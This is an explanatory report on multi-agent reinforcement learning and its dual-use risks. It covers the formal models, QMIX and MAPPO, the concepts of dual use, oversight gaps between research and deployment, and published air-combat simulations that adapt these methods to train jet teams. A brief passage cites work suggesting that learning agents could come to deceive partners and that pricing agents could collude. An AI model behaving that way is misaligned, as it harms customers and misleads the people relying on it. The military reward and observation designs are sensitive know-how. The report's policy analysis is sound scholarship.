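# Dual-use risks of multi-agent reinforcement learning in surveillance and military settings, and gaps in its oversight

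## How many agents learn to act together

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), a branch of machine learning, several software agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Liu and Tang, 2023) reviews work on traffic lights, self-driving cars, drones, factories, financial trading and network security. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making Applications* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2025) mentions disaster rescue and simulated military confrontations in the same sentence. MARL is dual-use, meaning it can serve both civilian and military or harmful ends, because its methods depend very little on what the agents are for.

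An agent is anything that takes in information and picks actions, such as a drone, a traffic light or a player in a video game. Its observation is the information it takes in at a given moment, which usually covers only part of the situation. After the agent acts, the environment returns a reward, a number that the designer defines and that training is meant to maximise. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network. Training runs the situation repeatedly, mostly in simulation, and adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

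### Two formal models

Reinforcement learning for a single agent uses the Markov decision process, a model in which the agent acts, the world changes state with some probability, and a reward follows. The model assumes that the rules by which the world responds stay fixed, so it cannot account for a second agent that is also learning. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) proposed replacing it with the Markov game, a model from game theory. A Markov game has a set of states $S$ and, for each of $k$ agents, a set of actions $A_1, \dots, A_k$. A transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and one action from every agent. Each agent $i$ has its own reward function $R_i$, which also depends on every agent's action. It tries to maximise its expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting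 for less according to a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If all the reward functions are the same, the game is cooperative. If there are two agents with exactly opposite rewards, the game is zero-sum, which is the case Littman worked out.

Littman's agents see the whole state. A drone with one camera does not, and for teams of that kind researchers mostly use the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by the list $\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$:

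- $I$ is the set of agents, $S$ the set of states and $A_i$ the set of actions open to agent $i$.
- $T$ gives the probability of moving from one state to the next under the team's joint action.
- $R$ is a single reward that the whole team shares.
- $O_i$ is the set of things agent $i$ can observe, and $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations.
- $H$, the horizon, is the number of steps before the task ends, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor again.

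An agent can rarely tell the state of its environment from one observation, so its policy $\pi_i$ maps its whole history of observations and actions to its next action. The solution is a joint policy, which consists of one policy for each agent.

Finding the best joint policy is very hard. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations per step, over five steps, each agent can face 31 different observation histories. Each therefore has $2^{31}$ possible deterministic policies, about two billion, and the pair has around $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ joint policies. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) proved that no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time, even with only two agents, and that exact solution most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Practical MARL methods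 therefore search for good policies without guaranteeing the best one.

### Two drones, two zones

In a simple example of this learning, two search drones each choose one of two zones without seeing the other's choice in advance. The team receives a reward of 10 if they choose different zones and 0 otherwise.

| | Drone B goes north | Drone B goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone A goes north** | 0 | 10 |
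| **Drone A goes south** | 10 | 0 |

If each drone flips a fair coin, they split up half the time and earn 5 on average. A convention such as "A north, B south" earns 10 every time, and so does the reverse.

Let $p$ be the probability that drone A goes north and $q$ the probability that drone B does. The expected reward is $10[p(1-q) + (1-p)q]$. Its slope is $10(1-2q)$ with respect to $p$ and $10(1-2p)$ with respect to $q$. Both slopes are zero at $p = q = 0.5$, so coin-flipping is a balance point, but an unstable one. Training uses random samples, and eventually a round in which A goes north and B goes south earns the reward of 10 and moves $p$ up to, say, 0.6 and $q$ down to 0.4. The expected reward is now 5.2, and the slopes are +2 for $p$ and −2 for $q$, which push both drones further in the same directions. The expected reward rises to 6.8 at 0.8 and 0.2, 9.05 at 0.95 and 0.05, and the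 maximum of 10 at 1 and 0. If A had gone south and B north in that first successful round, the drones would have settled on the opposite convention.

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) analyses this same game, with a reward of 1 instead of 10, and proves that gradient training of two separate policies can reach an optimum. Claus and Boutilier (1998) had already observed separate learners reaching one in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, using the mirror image of the game, which pays 10 when the agents match. Their agents used the simplest form of Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a running estimate $Q(a)$ of what each action $a$ pays and, after every reward $r$, moves the estimate for the action it took a little towards $r$. While the agents acted at random, both estimates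 hovered around 5, so neither action looked better. Once the agents began to favour whichever action had the higher estimate, small chance differences between the estimates grew into a convention. Each of the two possible conventions emerged in about half of the trials. The experimenters had chosen the payoffs and the learning rule, but these did not determine which convention a given run would reach.

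To speed up learning, developers often train one network and put a copy in every agent, but this can limit the team's performance. If both drones run the same policy on the same input, each goes north with the same probability $\alpha$, and the team's expected reward is $20\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which never exceeds 5. Developers usually address this by giving each agent its own identity number as an input, so that one network can produce different behaviour for different agents. Fu and colleagues tried this on a small grid world where two agents must cross a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The shared policy scored −0.64 without identity numbers and reached the optimum of −0.48 with them.

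### Why independent learning is unstable

Claus and Boutilier's agents learned separately, each ignoring the other, and it worked. It often doesn't. From the point of view of one agent, the others are part of the environment, and that environment keeps changing because the others are learning too. An estimate built up over the last thousand rounds describes partners who have since changed their behaviour. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it removes the guarantee that Q-learning will converge. (Some methods exploit the same dependence and learn to act so that other learners change in one's favour, which is known as opponent shaping.)

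Learners that do settle on a joint choice may still settle on a poor one. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, the best pair of actions pays 11, but if one agent plays its part while its partner plays the second-best option, the team loses 30. These losses make the best actions look bad during early random play, so the agents begin with a safe pair worth 5. They then move through a pair worth 6 to one worth 7 and stay there, because either agent would lower the team's reward by changing its action alone.

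A shared reward adds a second difficulty, because it does not show which agent earned it. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns to do the job and another learns to contribute little. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) tested independent Q-learners in six combat scenarios in the video game StarCraft II, with one learner per unit. The learners did not learn to win consistently in any of the scenarios, and training was highly unstable.

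### Training together and acting apart

One could treat the whole team as a single large agent that sees everything and issues every action. That removes the instability, but it needs fast and reliable communication for as long as the team operates. The number of joint actions also explodes: ten drones with five actions each have 9,765,625 of them. (The growth is not universal. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* gives a case where a fixed set of controls is merely divided among more agents, and there the total stays the same.)

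Most current methods take a middle route, centralised training with decentralised execution. During training in a simulator, the algorithm can use the true state and every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations, and Amato notes that the agents then need no communication during execution. Two well-known methods of this kind, QMIX and MAPPO, use the extra training information in quite different ways.

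**QMIX** is value-based, which means that it learns how much each action is worth and derives the policy from that. Every agent $a$ has a network that gives a score $Q_a$ to each of its possible actions, based on its own history. During training a second network, the mixer, combines the scores of the chosen actions into $Q_{tot}$, an estimate of the team's future reward. Rashid and colleagues impose one condition on the mixer:

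$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a.$$

If one agent's own value rises while the others stay the same, the team value never falls. So when each agent picks its own highest-scoring action, the combination also has the highest team value. Ten drones with five actions each can therefore make ten separate choices instead of searching 9,765,625 joint actions.

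The designers enforce the condition by keeping the mixer's weights from going negative. Separate networks generate those weights from the full state, so one agent's score can count for a lot in one situation and hardly at all in another. Training reduces the squared difference between $Q_{tot}$ and a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the best value at the next step. The correction passes back through the mixer into every agent's network, which is how the shared reward is divided among the agents. The agents no longer need the mixer once training ends.

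Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition networks added the agents' scores together. Rashid and colleagues built a two-step game to show the limits of this approach. In that game, the older method learned to take a branch worth 7, while their own method, QMIX, found the one worth 8. QMIX also performed best across the six StarCraft scenarios.

Its condition rules out some problems, including that of the two drones. Going north is good for drone A if B goes south and bad if B goes north, so no single score for "north" can move the team value in the right direction in both cases. Fu and colleagues prove that no method of this family can represent the drones' payoff table exactly. In practice, QMIX still found one of the two conventions when the agents explored mostly around their current best actions, though its values elsewhere in the table were wrong. It failed on the bridge, where the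 same dilemma plays out over many steps, with a score of −1.18.

**MAPPO**, short for multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, is a policy-based method, so it adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) adapted it from a standard single-agent algorithm in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. It trains two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy and chooses actions from local observations. The critic uses global information to estimate how much reward to expect, and is needed only during training. The policy learns from the advantage, which is the reward received minus the reward the critic predicted. In the opening example of two drones, the critic learns to predict 5. A reward of 10 therefore gives an advantage of +5 and makes both drones more likely to repeat what they did, while a reward of 0 gives an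 advantage of −5 and makes them less likely to.

The algorithm also limits the size of each step. Write $\rho$ for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and $\hat{A}$ for the advantage. Training maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ within a narrow band around 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a drone that went north with probability 0.5 gains nothing further in that update once the probability passes 0.6. Short steps mean that each agent's partners shift less between one update and the next. The formula contains nothing specific to a task, and Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *DRG-MAPPO*, train simulated air-combat teams with the same one.

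Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with QMIX on 23 StarCraft maps and found it at least as good on most. The gap was widest on some of the hard maps. On one, with 27 units against 30, MAPPO won 93.8% of games and QMIX 39.1%. A version without the global critic, in which each agent learned from local information only, did better than the theory would suggest. It won 69.5% of games on that map but came close to full MAPPO on nearly all the others. Independent learning therefore works better than the Q-learning results imply, at least with small policy updates and careful tuning, and the benefit of central information varies considerably between tasks. The code is public, and the experiments ran on desktop machines with one consumer graphics card each. Earlier landmark systems for StarCraft and Dota had used tens of thousands of processor cores.

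### Opponents and messages

Self-play trains a competing agent against a copy of itself, or against another learner of the same design, so its opponent improves as it does. Littman tried an early form of it in 1994, in a soccer game on a four-by-five grid. A Q-learner trained against an identical learner won 76.3% of its games against a hand-written player, while one trained against a random opponent won 26.1%. Littman attributed part of that success to luck, and his next test supported this. He froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The self-play Q-learner won no games against its challenger, because its play was deterministic and, in this game as in rock-paper-scissors, every predictable attack has a perfect counter. A variant that planned for the worst possible opponent and randomised its moves still won 37.5% of its games against its own challenger. A high win rate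 in self-play is therefore weak evidence of how well a policy will perform against an adversary who studies it.

Agents can also learn to communicate. The designer gives them a channel, and training determines what they send and how they respond. Zhou and colleagues divide the methods into two groups. In the first, agents learn to send messages through reward, as they learn any other action. In the second, messages are strings of numbers passed between the agents' networks, so the training signal can travel back through the channel and adjust the sender. Some systems also learn when not to send messages, to fit a limited bandwidth. A single bit would be enough for the two drones. If A signals its choice, B takes the other zone, and they no longer need a fixed convention. Fu and colleagues tested a similar case with four agents that each had to choose a different option. Of the 256 possible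 joint actions, 24 succeed. Agents that acted independently always settled on one of the 24, while agents that could see the choices made before their own learned to use all of them.

### Learned and scripted coordination

Many machines coordinate without MARL. Jin and colleagues sort the approaches to cooperative decision-making into five families: written rules, game theory, evolutionary algorithms, MARL and language models. In the two-zone example, an engineer could script the drones by writing "A north, B south" into the program. Flocking software uses more general rules, such as keeping a minimum distance and matching the neighbours' heading, and hundreds of machines can move together this way without having learned anything. A central planner is a single program that gathers information from all the drones, computes an assignment and sends out orders. It may find the best assignment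 every time, but the drones depend on their link to the planner. In a team of language-model agents, the drones' controllers would exchange text until they agreed. If their developers never trained them together on a shared reward, the team is multi-agent but doesn't use MARL. Some developers do add such training.

The word "swarm" covers any group of machines that coordinate, whether they use learned policies or written rules. News of a drone swarm is therefore not evidence, on its own, that anyone used MARL. Many systems combine both. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, for example, the learned policy picks from a dozen commands and a conventional autopilot flies the aircraft.

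Learned policies do not always beat hand-written rules. Rashid and colleagues included a crude script in their StarCraft tests that had each unit attack the nearest enemy until that enemy died, then attack the next. The script won almost every game with eight identical units a side, and it beat the value-decomposition networks on the two larger maps with mixed units. Unlike the learners, though, it had a full view of the map. Jin and colleagues consider written rules transparent and consistent but weak where conditions change quickly, and they see an advantage for MARL in those conditions.

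The transparency matters a lot to anyone who has to check such a system. A reviewer can read a scripted rule. If the drones learned their behavior, the reviewer can tell from the reward table that they will probably split up, but somebody has to run the trained policies and watch to find out which one goes north.

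## What dual use means for a learning algorithm

"Dual use" has two meanings. In export control, a dual-use item has both civilian and military uses. In the life sciences, dual-use research is work done for a good purpose that someone else could use to cause serious harm. Discussions of AI often conflate the two, but a MARL algorithm can be dual-use in one sense and not in the other.

### Military use and misuse

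*Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) traces the term to export control. The EU's regulation applies it to any item, including software and technology, that has both civil and military uses, according to *Dual use export controls*, a summary on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex. Under this definition, a military use counts even if it harms nobody. The US definition, in *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), adds uses related to terrorism and weapons of mass destruction to the military ones.

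The life-science sense drew policymakers' attention in 2001, when Australian scientists engineered a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. *Dual-use decision making* recounts that the work might have helped control rodent plagues, but mousepox is related to smallpox, and someone could have tried something similar on a virus that infects people. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) later presented the two meanings together. Earlier policies had tried to stop the spread of materials and technologies, and *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes the council's report as shifting the focus to research itself.

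A US advisory board then defined a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern". *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* quotes the definition, which covers work whose results someone could foreseeably and "directly" misapply to threaten, for example, public health or national security. The word "directly" makes the definition hard for an algorithm to meet, because someone who downloads an algorithm has to do a good deal more work before they can harm anyone with it. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) applies the life-science sense of dual use to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. It defines dual use as the malicious reuse of research developed without harmful intent, which excludes both accidental harm and tools whose main purpose is harmful.

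If an army uses MARL to route supply trucks to its field hospitals, the algorithm is dual-use for export control because it has civilian and military uses, but nobody is misusing it. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens, 2026) gives a real case of this kind, a quantum brain scanner that checks soldiers for damage from explosions. Conversely, pricing agents that learn to keep prices high harm customers without any military involvement. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) cites work in law and economics suggesting that pricing software could collude even without explicit communication.

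Police surveillance of a protest can also be a serious misuse, even without military involvement. The EU regulation partly covers such misuse despite its civil–military definition, since exporters need authorisation for cybersurveillance items that are likely to be used for internal repression. The Human Brain Project, a large neuroscience programme, also looked beyond military uses. EU funding rules limited it to civil applications, but its ethics team examined political, security, intelligence and military uses, as *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* describes.

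Hähnel also distinguishes three views of where dual use lies. Determinists look for it in the object itself, contextualists in the setting where people use it, and intentionalists in the user's aims. On the intentionalist view almost any object counts as dual-use, which doesn't help in deciding what to review. Hähnel favours the contextualist view, with elements of the other two. His example is a pattern-recognition algorithm that could pick out military targets or, after some adaptation, cancer cells.

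### Three jobs for the same two drones

The two drones in the earlier example earn a reward of 10 for choosing different zones and 0 for choosing the same one. In an earthquake search, the zones are two collapsed streets. In crowd monitoring, they are two ends of a square full of protesters, and in an attack they are two targets. The payoff table and the learning process are the same in all three cases, so someone who saw only the algorithm and the payoffs could not tell which job the drones were learning.

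A working system needs much more than this.

| What the builders must add | Earthquake search | Crowd monitoring | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensors** | Detection of survivors | Cameras that can follow people | Sensors that can tell targets from everything else |
| **Data** | Maps and simulated rubble | Footage of crowds, perhaps identity records | Models of terrain, targets and defences |
| **Reward** | Survivors found | Share of the crowd in view | Military effect, with penalties for losses or unlawful harm |
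| **Hardware** | Ordinary drones | Ordinary drones | Armed aircraft |
| **Authority to act** | Rescue command, aviation rules | A legal basis for surveillance | Military command, the law of armed conflict |

Some moves between the columns take much more work than others. A rescue team's drones already carry cameras and fly over people, so turning them to crowd monitoring takes mainly new data, a new reward and permission. Turning them into weapons takes a lot more. The learning problem may also change, because targets, unlike survivors, may hide or shoot back, and the game is then no longer purely cooperative. Engineers would probably have to train a new policy for each job, but they could reuse the training algorithm unchanged.

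### The case for leaving generic algorithms alone

If so much has to be added, perhaps nobody needs to scrutinise the algorithm. The argument has four premises:

- Generic algorithms are far from use.
- They add little uplift. Uplift is how much easier a piece of research makes a harmful use, compared with what was already available.
- Substitutes exist, so anyone who lacked this algorithm would use another.
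- Responsibility lies with whoever applies the algorithm.

Some MARL papers address dual use briefly, in the checklists that conferences have researchers fill in. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the question of safeguards irrelevant because the work is "mainly about theoretical aspects". *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same because it releases no models or datasets with dual-use concerns. Both answers may well be correct, since the question concerns the release of risky data and models, and conference guidance expects many papers to be foundational. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and claims "no possible risks" because it studies trustworthy MARL. That doesn't follow, since a team of drones that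 keeps working in bad conditions is as useful to an army as to a rescue service. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) denies in one answer that the research enables any harmful application, then names tracking and autonomous weapons as possible uses in the next.

The more rows of the table a piece of work fills, the closer it is to use. QMIX, the value-based method that Rashid and colleagues introduced, fills none. A policy trained in their StarCraft scenarios can't control a real drone, even though the scenarios have armed units and enemies, because it reads game data and issues game commands. The combat theme has some influence on research, because people who compare algorithms on these maps will favour the ones that win small battles. A realistic simulator is a bigger step towards use, because it supplies training data and imitates real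 sensors and machines, which gives a policy trained in it some chance of working outside. The air-combat paper by Liu and colleagues adds a combat reward and a set of flight commands, but it still lacks the aircraft, real sensor readings and authority to fire.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the gap between civilian and military applications of modern AI is "unusually small" and that many military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research. Of the 26 systems they list, 14 are deployed and two involve drone swarms. The list is good evidence that militaries field AI, but only weak evidence that they field MARL, because it gives each system's developer, purpose and status but not its learning method.

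Uplift is harder to judge because it depends on who the user is. Anyone can download MAPPO and train a team with it on a desktop computer. An air force with its own engineers and simulators may gain little from that, while a small group may gain a lot. A realistic simulator likewise saves the most work for people who could not have built one. Liu and colleagues' paper is the closest of the four to a weapon, but its uplift to a major air force could still be low if that force already has something better in secret, which outsiders can't check. Even the life sciences, which have worked on such questions for two decades, have no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026).

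Dafoe and colleagues give a reason to expect generic work on cooperation to advance harmful capabilities to some degree. An agent that learns to send messages others will believe has also learned something about deceiving them. Understanding a partner's needs is close to understanding an opponent's weaknesses, and the ability to make credible promises also makes threats credible. They still think large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm, because cooperation by definition benefits those who take part. Gains in coercion tend to cancel out when both sides have them, much as two chess players who both train end up about level, and destructive capabilities can cancel out through deterrence.

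The argument that gains on opposing sides cancel out holds better for some uses than for others. People in a monitored square do not become better at monitoring the police, so the police's gain is not offset. Dafoe and colleagues say the argument is strongest where coercion only transfers wealth and destroys nothing. They also suggest looking for skills that favour cooperation, such as communication over a channel that the receiver is free to ignore. If such skills exist, even generic algorithms differ in risk, and a reviewer could distinguish some of the riskier ones from the safer ones without knowing the application.

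The premise about substitutes is strong for general algorithms. Someone without QMIX could use MAPPO, and for easy tasks a few hand-written rules might be enough, as they were in some of the StarCraft tests. The algorithms are less interchangeable on hard tasks, where MAPPO sometimes won far more games than QMIX. Good simulators are probably harder to replace, because somebody has to build them and check them against real machines. A combat paper may be easy to replace for a reader who already has the simulator and the algorithm.

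But the premise is flawed when everyone relies on it. If ten published algorithms could each do the job, removing any one would change nothing, so all ten would pass the test. Yet a user with none of them would be much worse off. The existence of substitutes is therefore a good reason not to blame a single paper, but it hardly justifies ignoring what the whole field makes possible.

The person who picks the reward decides what the drones will do, and the inventor of QMIX could not have foreseen every reward. That is a fair reason not to hold the inventor of a general algorithm responsible for how it is used, and it partly applies to benchmarks and simulators with many civilian uses. It does not apply to the air-combat paper, whose researchers chose the combat reward themselves and were therefore already applying the algorithm.

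Many researchers think that users are not solely responsible for misuse. Kaffee and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 59% of NLP professionals agreed that building easily misusable systems is unethical. In their own survey, 77% of respondents called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse. Only 48 people completed this survey, nearly all from Europe and North America, and they probably cared more about the subject than their peers did.

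Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, objects that a focus on researchers' intentions misses how harm arises as other people circulate and repurpose their work. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, turn a similar worry into a small model. If $n$ parties share responsibility and each coordinates with probability $\alpha$, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

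$$\rho(n) = \frac{\alpha^{n-1}}{n}.$$

With their default values of six parties and $\alpha = 0.95$, this comes to about 13%. They chose both the formula and the values, and they assume the share is 100% once somebody holds a binding veto, so the 13% illustrates their claim but isn't evidence for it. Their underlying point is more plausible than the number. If each party can pass responsibility down to the next, there may be nobody left to check.

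### Five stages from research to use

To see who could check, it helps to follow the two drones from a university to a city square.

| Stage | What happens | Who knows what |
|---|---|---|
| **Research** | A university group invents a coordination algorithm and publishes it | Reviewers can study the method but not its future users |
| **Released code** | The group posts its code online | Anyone can download it, and the group may never learn who did |
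| **Integration into a product** | A company chooses a reward, trains a policy and sells drones that run it | The company knows the reward and the test results, which buyers may not see |
| **Deployment** | A police force buys the drones and decides what they are for | The police know the purpose but perhaps not how the policy behaves outside its tests |
| **Individual use** | An operator sends the drones over a particular crowd | The operator sees the crowd but may not know why the drones act as they do |

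An oversight gap is a stage in this chain at which no single body has both the duty to review the risk and the information to do so. For example, the university group may understand the algorithm's failures better than anyone, but it has no say over the police force. The police force may have a legal duty to assess the drones and no way to find out what reward the company used.

Militaries have a similar problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that armed forces around the world worry about lacking the AI expertise to keep their doctrine and rules up to date, while AI researchers are often unaware that their work may affect combat. Sahoo and colleagues also point to earlier decisions, such as whether a university accepts military funding or partners with a defence company. They argue that institutions leave these decisions to individual researchers' preferences and that no one has both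 the authority and the obligation to stop a transfer. Their position paper does not survey how universities make these decisions.

Under the EU regulation, publishing code for everyone can attract less review than sending it to one person abroad. A researcher who sends a controlled item abroad electronically can count as an exporter. But the regulation excludes software that is "generally available to the public", according to *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG).

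Researchers in different fields also consider dual use at different stages. The NLP researchers whom Kaffee and colleagues surveyed thought about misuse mostly while choosing a project and writing it up, and less after submission, although harms are often easier to identify once the code or model exists. By contrast, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) report in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that discussion of AI models in biology concentrates on testing and safeguards after training. They want a review before development starts. In engineering and technology, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) cite a 2015 study in which 11% of senior journal editors had come across dual-use questions in submitted papers. The low figure could mean that such questions are rare, or that few editors were looking for them.

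A judgement made at one stage can also stop being valid at the next. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens note that a technology may raise no concern in a laboratory on a government science grant but look different once a defence company acquires it. Many German universities have tried to settle the matter at the start with civil clauses, which commit them to teaching and research for civilian purposes only. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) concedes that these clauses cannot rule out the military relevance of civilian research, and recommends looking for specific points where civilian and military development can diverge. For the two drones, that point would probably come when the company chooses the reward, and a university's civil clause does not bind the company.

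## From research benchmarks to air combat and drone swarms

Open MARL methods are easiest to trace into military research in air combat. Researchers publish what each simulated aircraft observes, what earns it a reward and which earlier algorithm they built on. Armed forces and their suppliers reveal much less about the aircraft they fly. The evidence that civilian methods have entered military research is therefore strong, but there is only weak evidence that any real swarm learned to coordinate through training.

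### Two jets against two

Two 2026 papers from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describe methods for training two simulated jets to fight two others beyond visual range, where pilots can't see each other and depend on radar and long-range missiles. Liu and colleagues call their method DRG-MAPPO. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, call theirs ACE-MAPPO. Both use an arena of 200 by 100 kilometres, and every aircraft starts with four missiles. The papers share several authors as well as the scenario, so neither independently confirms the other.

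Both groups model the fight as a Dec-POMDP, the same model that fits two search drones, and both extend MAPPO. One network controls both jets of a team. It picks from a short list of commands, such as turning, climbing, evading or launching a missile, and conventional flight software carries them out.

In ACE-MAPPO, each jet observes 19 numbers. Eight describe its own position, speed, orientation and remaining missiles, six describe the nearest enemy, and five describe the nearest incoming missile. None describes its teammate, although the paper is about cooperation. Both jets run the same network, so they behave differently only because they are in different places or because the policy is partly random. Any cooperation between them has to come from having trained together.

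DRG-MAPPO gives each jet more information, with separate entries for the jet itself, its teammate, the enemies it has detected and the missiles coming at it. The network combines these entries using an attention mechanism, which learns how much each entry matters to the others. A high-level policy assigns each jet a role, such as leader or supporter, at fixed intervals, and a low-level policy chooses commands to suit that role. Liu and colleagues write that the jets act strictly on local observations, but their formula for choosing a command includes a summary of the global state. If the formula is right, a real jet would need a data link, or some other way of knowing the whole battle, to act as it did in training.

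The rewards are similar. A team is rewarded for winning and penalised for losing, but an untrained team rarely wins, so the researchers add smaller intermediate rewards and penalties. A jet is rewarded for pointing at a nearby enemy and penalised when a missile approaches. DRG-MAPPO also factors in kills and losses and penalises leaving the arena. Neither simulation includes airliners, neutral aircraft or anyone trying to surrender, so the agents cannot observe them and receive no penalty for harming them. The policy's input also labels which aircraft are enemies. On a real battlefield, another system or a person would have to identify them first.

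Liu and colleagues do not reward cooperative behaviour such as concentrating fire on one enemy, and they stress that it emerges in training. But they also train the network to predict which enemy comes first in a hand-written ranking, which favours enemies that the team's missiles are already tracking. This side task teaches the jets a good part of the behaviour, and a reviewer who read only the reward function would miss it.

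Li and colleagues change the training process instead. They periodically make a few slightly altered copies of the policy, test them in combat and blend the best one into the original if it does clearly better. They also replay the most useful past fights. The pool of opponents starts with only a rule-based agent written in their laboratory. Learned policies join once they beat that agent often enough, and the opponents get harder as the policy improves.

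### What came from StarCraft

The six StarCraft scenarios in which Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX grew into a public benchmark, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with QMIX on 23 of its maps. The benchmark's small battles look much like the air-combat tasks.

| | StarCraft benchmark | DRG-MAPPO | ACE-MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team** | 2 to 27 units | 2 jets | 2 jets |
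| **What an agent observes** | Itself, and the allies and enemies within its sight range | Itself, its teammate, detected enemies, incoming missiles and a summary of the battle | Itself, the nearest enemy and the nearest missile |
| **Actions** | Move, stop or attack a chosen enemy | 12 flight and weapon commands | 10 flight and weapon commands |
| **Reward** | Damage, kills and victory | Victory, kills, losses, position, missile threat and leaving the arena | Victory, defeat, position and missile threat |

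The benchmark gave researchers a common set of tasks for ranking algorithms, and the air-combat papers draw on that ranking. Liu and colleagues compare their method with standard MAPPO, a version of MAPPO with graph attention, QMIX, IPPO (in which each agent learns independently) and HAPPO, another related algorithm. QMIX and IPPO did worst, and standard MAPPO ranked above them. A team starting on air combat could have guessed most of this from the StarCraft results and saved some work, which is a small but real uplift.

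The resemblance is good evidence that researchers can move a method from a game to a military simulation without new theory. It is much weaker evidence that military research depends on the game, because the parts added in the two air-combat methods came from work that did not rely on the StarCraft benchmark. The attention mechanism comes from *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper on machine translation, and Liu and colleagues cite work on factory scheduling as an earlier use of graphs in MARL. Li and colleagues took their method of blending policies from research on single agents in continuous control tasks.

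A third air-combat project used even fewer resources. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) describe work at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica. They wrote a standard reinforcement-learning interface for a simulator developed by an institute of the Brazilian Air Force, so that open-source algorithms could run on it unmodified. The best results came from PPO, the single-agent algorithm behind MAPPO, with almost entirely default settings. Training two simulated F-16s to fight as a pair took a little over six hours.

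Dantas and colleagues therefore needed no specialised MARL algorithm to train a team. They gave both aircraft the same policy and the same view of the whole scene, and rewarded them as a team. In informal early tests with individual rewards, the agents had pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. The simulator, with its models of radars, missiles and data links, was the scarce component. The case supports the view that generic algorithms add little uplift, but it also shows how little work it can take to apply civilian software to a military simulation once somebody has the simulation.

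### What the win rates measure

DRG-MAPPO reached a peak win rate of 87% during its 2,500 training episodes, and ACE-MAPPO settled at around 90%. The two methods faced different opponents, so these figures don't show which is better. Liu and colleagues cite the ACE-MAPPO paper but did not include the method in their comparison.

A tournament between trained policies is more informative. Liu and colleagues ran 200 fights per pairing, and DRG-MAPPO won 69.9% on average. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 fights per pairing and report that their method had clear advantages over MAPPO and an evolutionary method, with the largest margin over IPPO. In both tournaments, the researchers had trained the opponents themselves, so the results rank the methods but don't show how any of them would do against an experienced pilot.

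Li and colleagues give a strong reason to distrust a high win rate. They trained one version against a fixed level of difficulty instead of the growing pool of opponents, and it also won most of its fights. They attribute this to overfitting, since the policy had learned to beat one strategy.

Dantas and colleagues judge their agents by reward, episode length and expert opinion. Brazilian fighter pilots watched recorded fights and recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. That suggests the tactics were sensible, but the pilots did not fly against the agents.

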